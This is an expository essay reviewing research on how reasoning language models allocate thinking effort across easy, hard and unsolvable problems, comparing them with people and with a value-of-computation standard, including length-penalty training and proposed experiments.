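A model can use more tokens on harder problems without using them well. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard by comparing people and language models with near-optimal policies, on a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning made a large difference to how well the models drew conclusions.

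Easy questions are a simpler check of how well a system decides how much to compute, because the best policy is to compute little on them. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In the smaller models, turning on reasoning roughly doubled the median number of tokens used on easy questions, where reasoning helped least. On hard questions, the increase was proportionally smaller and the extra tokens were more often useful.

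### Problems that are too hard

An agent should spend about as little thought on a problem it has almost no chance of solving as on one it can answer at once. If models estimated the benefit of more thinking, their effort should rise with problem difficulty and then fall.

In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that as puzzles got harder, reasoning models wrote more up to a point and then less, although they had tokens left. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others had solutions too long to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, and a stack of 15 takes at least 32,767 moves, all generated by the same short rule. A model that stops early on this puzzle may be avoiding a long answer rather than judging that it can't find one.

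The fall doesn't appear everywhere. *OckBench* (2025) compares nine combinations of OpenAI models and settings. Token use generally rose as problems became harder. On problems the models rarely solved, token use varied a lot and was often still large, which doesn't look like a small, fixed allowance for hopeless problems.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, asks which take longer, successful or failed attempts at the same problem. He reanalysed de Varda's data and the human experiments behind them, using six open reasoning models. Each figure in the table compares the lengths of successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

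| Task | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured grids | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Everyday physical and social inference | 11% longer | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

The human figure for everyday inference could be due to chance, and in relational reasoning each model made only five to eight errors. Most of the evidence comes from the grid puzzles, where failed traces also contained more hedging phrases, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", than successful traces of the same length.

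A very simple agent would produce the models' pattern of longer failures than successes, so the pattern isn't enough to conclude that people know when to give up and models don't. Suppose the agent has a one-in-five chance of solving a puzzle in each minute and always gives up after ten minutes. Its successes take 3.8 minutes on average, and all its failures take ten. Failures are shorter than successes only when something ends the unsuccessful attempts early.

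In people, that could be a judgment that the puzzle isn't worth more time, as Wang suggests, or it could be inattention. The quickest quarter of people's failed attempts at the grids had a median of 16 edits, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Because the data don't identify the participants, Wang can't separate those who gave up on a hopeless puzzle from those who hardly tried any of them. The model data have a similar limitation. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so a success and a failure on the same puzzle always come from different models. Most of the models also failed most of the grids. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 237 of 298 wrong.

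Even if the difference is real, people and models might be following the same rule. According to MIT News, developers reward reasoning models for correct answers and penalise them for wrong ones. If that is the whole reward, using more tokens doesn't reduce it, so a model following the VOC rule would continue as long as there was any chance of improvement. A person who keeps thinking gives up time she could spend on something else. Wang makes the related point that people and models could expect the same gain from another step and value it differently.

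### Changing how much a model thinks

Correlations with human times don't show that the extra tokens do anything. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of de Varda's tasks, from not at all to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, although people find two-digit addition harder.

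Models may write more about harder problems because they imitate training data in which those problems have longer worked solutions, just as they write more in an essay than in a text message. If a model answers just as accurately without its reasoning, the reasoning had no value on those tasks, and an agent following the value of computation (VOC) rule would have skipped it unless it took no time or compute.

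Hu and Wang ran a similar test for a different purpose. They used two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort to see whether the match with people's times changed. It hardly changed, at 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 on the transformed scale they used to average the correlations. They conclude that the effort setting caps how much the model writes, while training has already fixed how it spreads its tokens across problems. In their terms, the model follows a compiled policy rather than deciding at each moment whether to continue.

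This is plausible, but their experiment is a weak test of it. On arithmetic, the setting barely affected the number of tokens, so the match could hardly have changed. They acknowledge that their statistical tests were inconclusive. The finding may also be specific to the gpt-oss models, since changing the setting can multiply GPT-5's costs by 30 or more.

Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic are more useful because they bear on Vankov's explanation. Vankov and colleagues compared 12 sums, while Hu and Wang used 168, half in figures and half in words. They compared easier sums with harder ones in several ways, such as with and without carrying, and the harder sums took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down clearly when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same difference. A general habit of writing more about hard-looking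 subjects wouldn't produce such a specific match, although a detailed enough set of worked examples might.

Aryo Gema and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. These models evidently couldn't ignore their extra reasoning when it was unhelpful. For such a model, another step of reasoning can have negative value even without counting the compute it uses.

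### Training on the value of computation

If reasoning models persist because tokens are free, developers could try charging for them. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt with a reward based on the VOC. For a question x, a correct answer y and a chain of reasoning z, the reward is

log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

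The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The last term is a penalty of γ per token.

The researchers started with two small language models (3 billion and 8 billion parameters) and 4,096 training questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic. Each model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. The researchers kept the chains that scored above that question's average, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process for five rounds.

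The method compares each chain only with the three others for the same question. The second term of the reward is the same for all four, so it cancels out. The model therefore learns to imitate reasoning that is shorter, or more helpful, than its own other attempts. It learns that reasoning is unnecessary on a question only if some of the four chains are very short and do well. De Sabbata and colleagues also chose the penalty per token, γ, for convenience, setting it at 0.1 to bring the length penalty and the benefit of reasoning to a similar size. To earn the same reward at that setting, a chain ten tokens longer has to make the correct answer 2.7 times as likely.

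The baseline was STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own reasoning chains that reach the right answer, whatever their length. To test whether the models adjusted their effort, the researchers counted a question as easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens, hard questions | Tokens, easy questions | Easy compared with hard |
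|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, STaR | 47.4% | 195 | 128 | 34% fewer |
| 3 billion, VOC reward | 50.1% | 145 | 72 | 50% fewer |
| 8 billion, STaR | 61.9% | 202 | 129.5 | 36% fewer |
| 8 billion, VOC reward | 63.5% | 139 | 89 | 36% fewer |

Both models used fewer tokens without losing accuracy, but only the smaller one became better at telling easy questions from hard ones. The larger model cut its tokens on easy and hard questions by about the same proportion, so it learned to reason less but not more selectively. STaR, which doesn't penalize token use, had already produced the same amount of adjustment to difficulty.

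De Sabbata and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice questions from fields outside their training. The smaller model still used 36% fewer tokens than STaR, and the larger used 28% fewer. The smaller model's reduction was smaller on subjects that need several steps of reasoning, such as physics and engineering, and larger on subjects that mostly require recall. This is some evidence of a general skill at allocating effort. However, the smaller model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points above STaR's, while the larger model's was 3.8 points below, with margins of error of about 2.4 points on each score.

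Others soon applied length penalties to full-scale reasoning models. De Sabbata and colleagues mention 2025 work by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, who added one to the reward for correct answers in mathematics. Such a penalty needs no estimate of how much the reasoning helped, since the reward for a correct answer covers that. Commercial developers have meanwhile let users set roughly how much a model thinks, but this doesn't guarantee that the model uses that thinking where it helps.

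### Shared methods and shared training

Models from competing companies all tend to write more when working on harder problems. But these models were trained on much of the same text, and their developers use similar rewards, so their agreement is weak evidence that capable reasoners in general would divide effort this way.

Agreement with people is slightly stronger evidence, since people learned under different pressures. Fedorenko told MIT News that developers don't care whether their models solve problems the way people do, and that she finds the convergence striking. But the models learned from text that people wrote, including solutions that run longer where people found the work harder. Marko Dujmović, another critic of de Varda's study, compared the match to one between a bird and a car, which can behave alike in some ways without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues accept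 that their result doesn't establish a shared algorithm.

Experiments that change how models are trained can separate some of these explanations. Hu and Wang report one in which Hu and other colleagues trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of models that had learned through rewards. The smaller models still wrote long chains of reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. This suggests that copying longer solutions to harder problems isn't enough to produce the match, and that being rewarded for correct answers teaches a model something about where effort is useful. The smaller models may also have matched people less closely for other reasons, such as being less capable.

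Similar training doesn't guarantee similar effort either. In *OckBench*, moving to a larger model within the Qwen3.5 family improved accuracy and made the output up to 4.4 times shorter. GPT and Gemini models also had clearly different patterns of token use on the same problems. By contrast, *When to Think and When to Look* found that similarly sized models from two vision-language families used very similar numbers of tokens. It attributes this to the capability of the language model inside each system, since the image-processing parts made little difference.

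Unfamiliar tasks would be a better test, because a model can't have memorised how long their solutions usually are, but there is little evidence from them. The savings that De Sabbata and colleagues achieved carried over to new subjects, but the questions were still exam questions. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to reason on general tasks do worse on financial problems. That finding is about accuracy, and a model could have a general method for deciding when to stop but lack the knowledge to answer correctly.

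A token count is also a crude measure of how a model allocates effort, because it gives only the total for each problem. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* makes a finer comparison, using a small network that learned to choose, at each step of a navigation task, between moving and first imagining a series of moves. The researchers made the network follow the exact moves of each human participant and compared its probability of imagining more moves at each position with how long the participant had paused there. A similar comparison for language models would show whether they hesitate at the same points within a problem as people do.

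None of these studies of language models identifies what inside a model makes it stop reasoning. De Varda suspects that the real computation happens in an abstract form that the written reasoning reflects only loosely, since the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. If so, researchers looking for a common method would have to find the internal activity that precedes stopping. They could identify it while a model does mathematics, alter it so that the model stops sooner, and test whether the same change makes the model stop sooner on legal questions. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model has one stopping mechanism for both. Repeating the test in models with different training would show whether they had arrived at the same mechanism.

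Finding a common mechanism wouldn't show that it values computation correctly, but an experiment Wang proposes could. Researchers would give a model the same problem many times, with a randomly chosen token limit each time, and record how often it was right at each limit. This would give a performance profile for that model on that problem. Suppose its accuracy were 40% after 1,000 tokens, 60% after 2,000 and 61% after 4,000, and a correct answer were worth 10 cents. The second thousand tokens would be worth 2 cents, and the next two thousand together would be worth a tenth of a cent. If tokens cost half a cent per thousand, the model should stop at around 2,000. If models without imposed limits stopped near such points on many unrelated problems, and changed where they stopped when the price changed, they would be behaving as the VOC rule requires, whatever mechanism they used.
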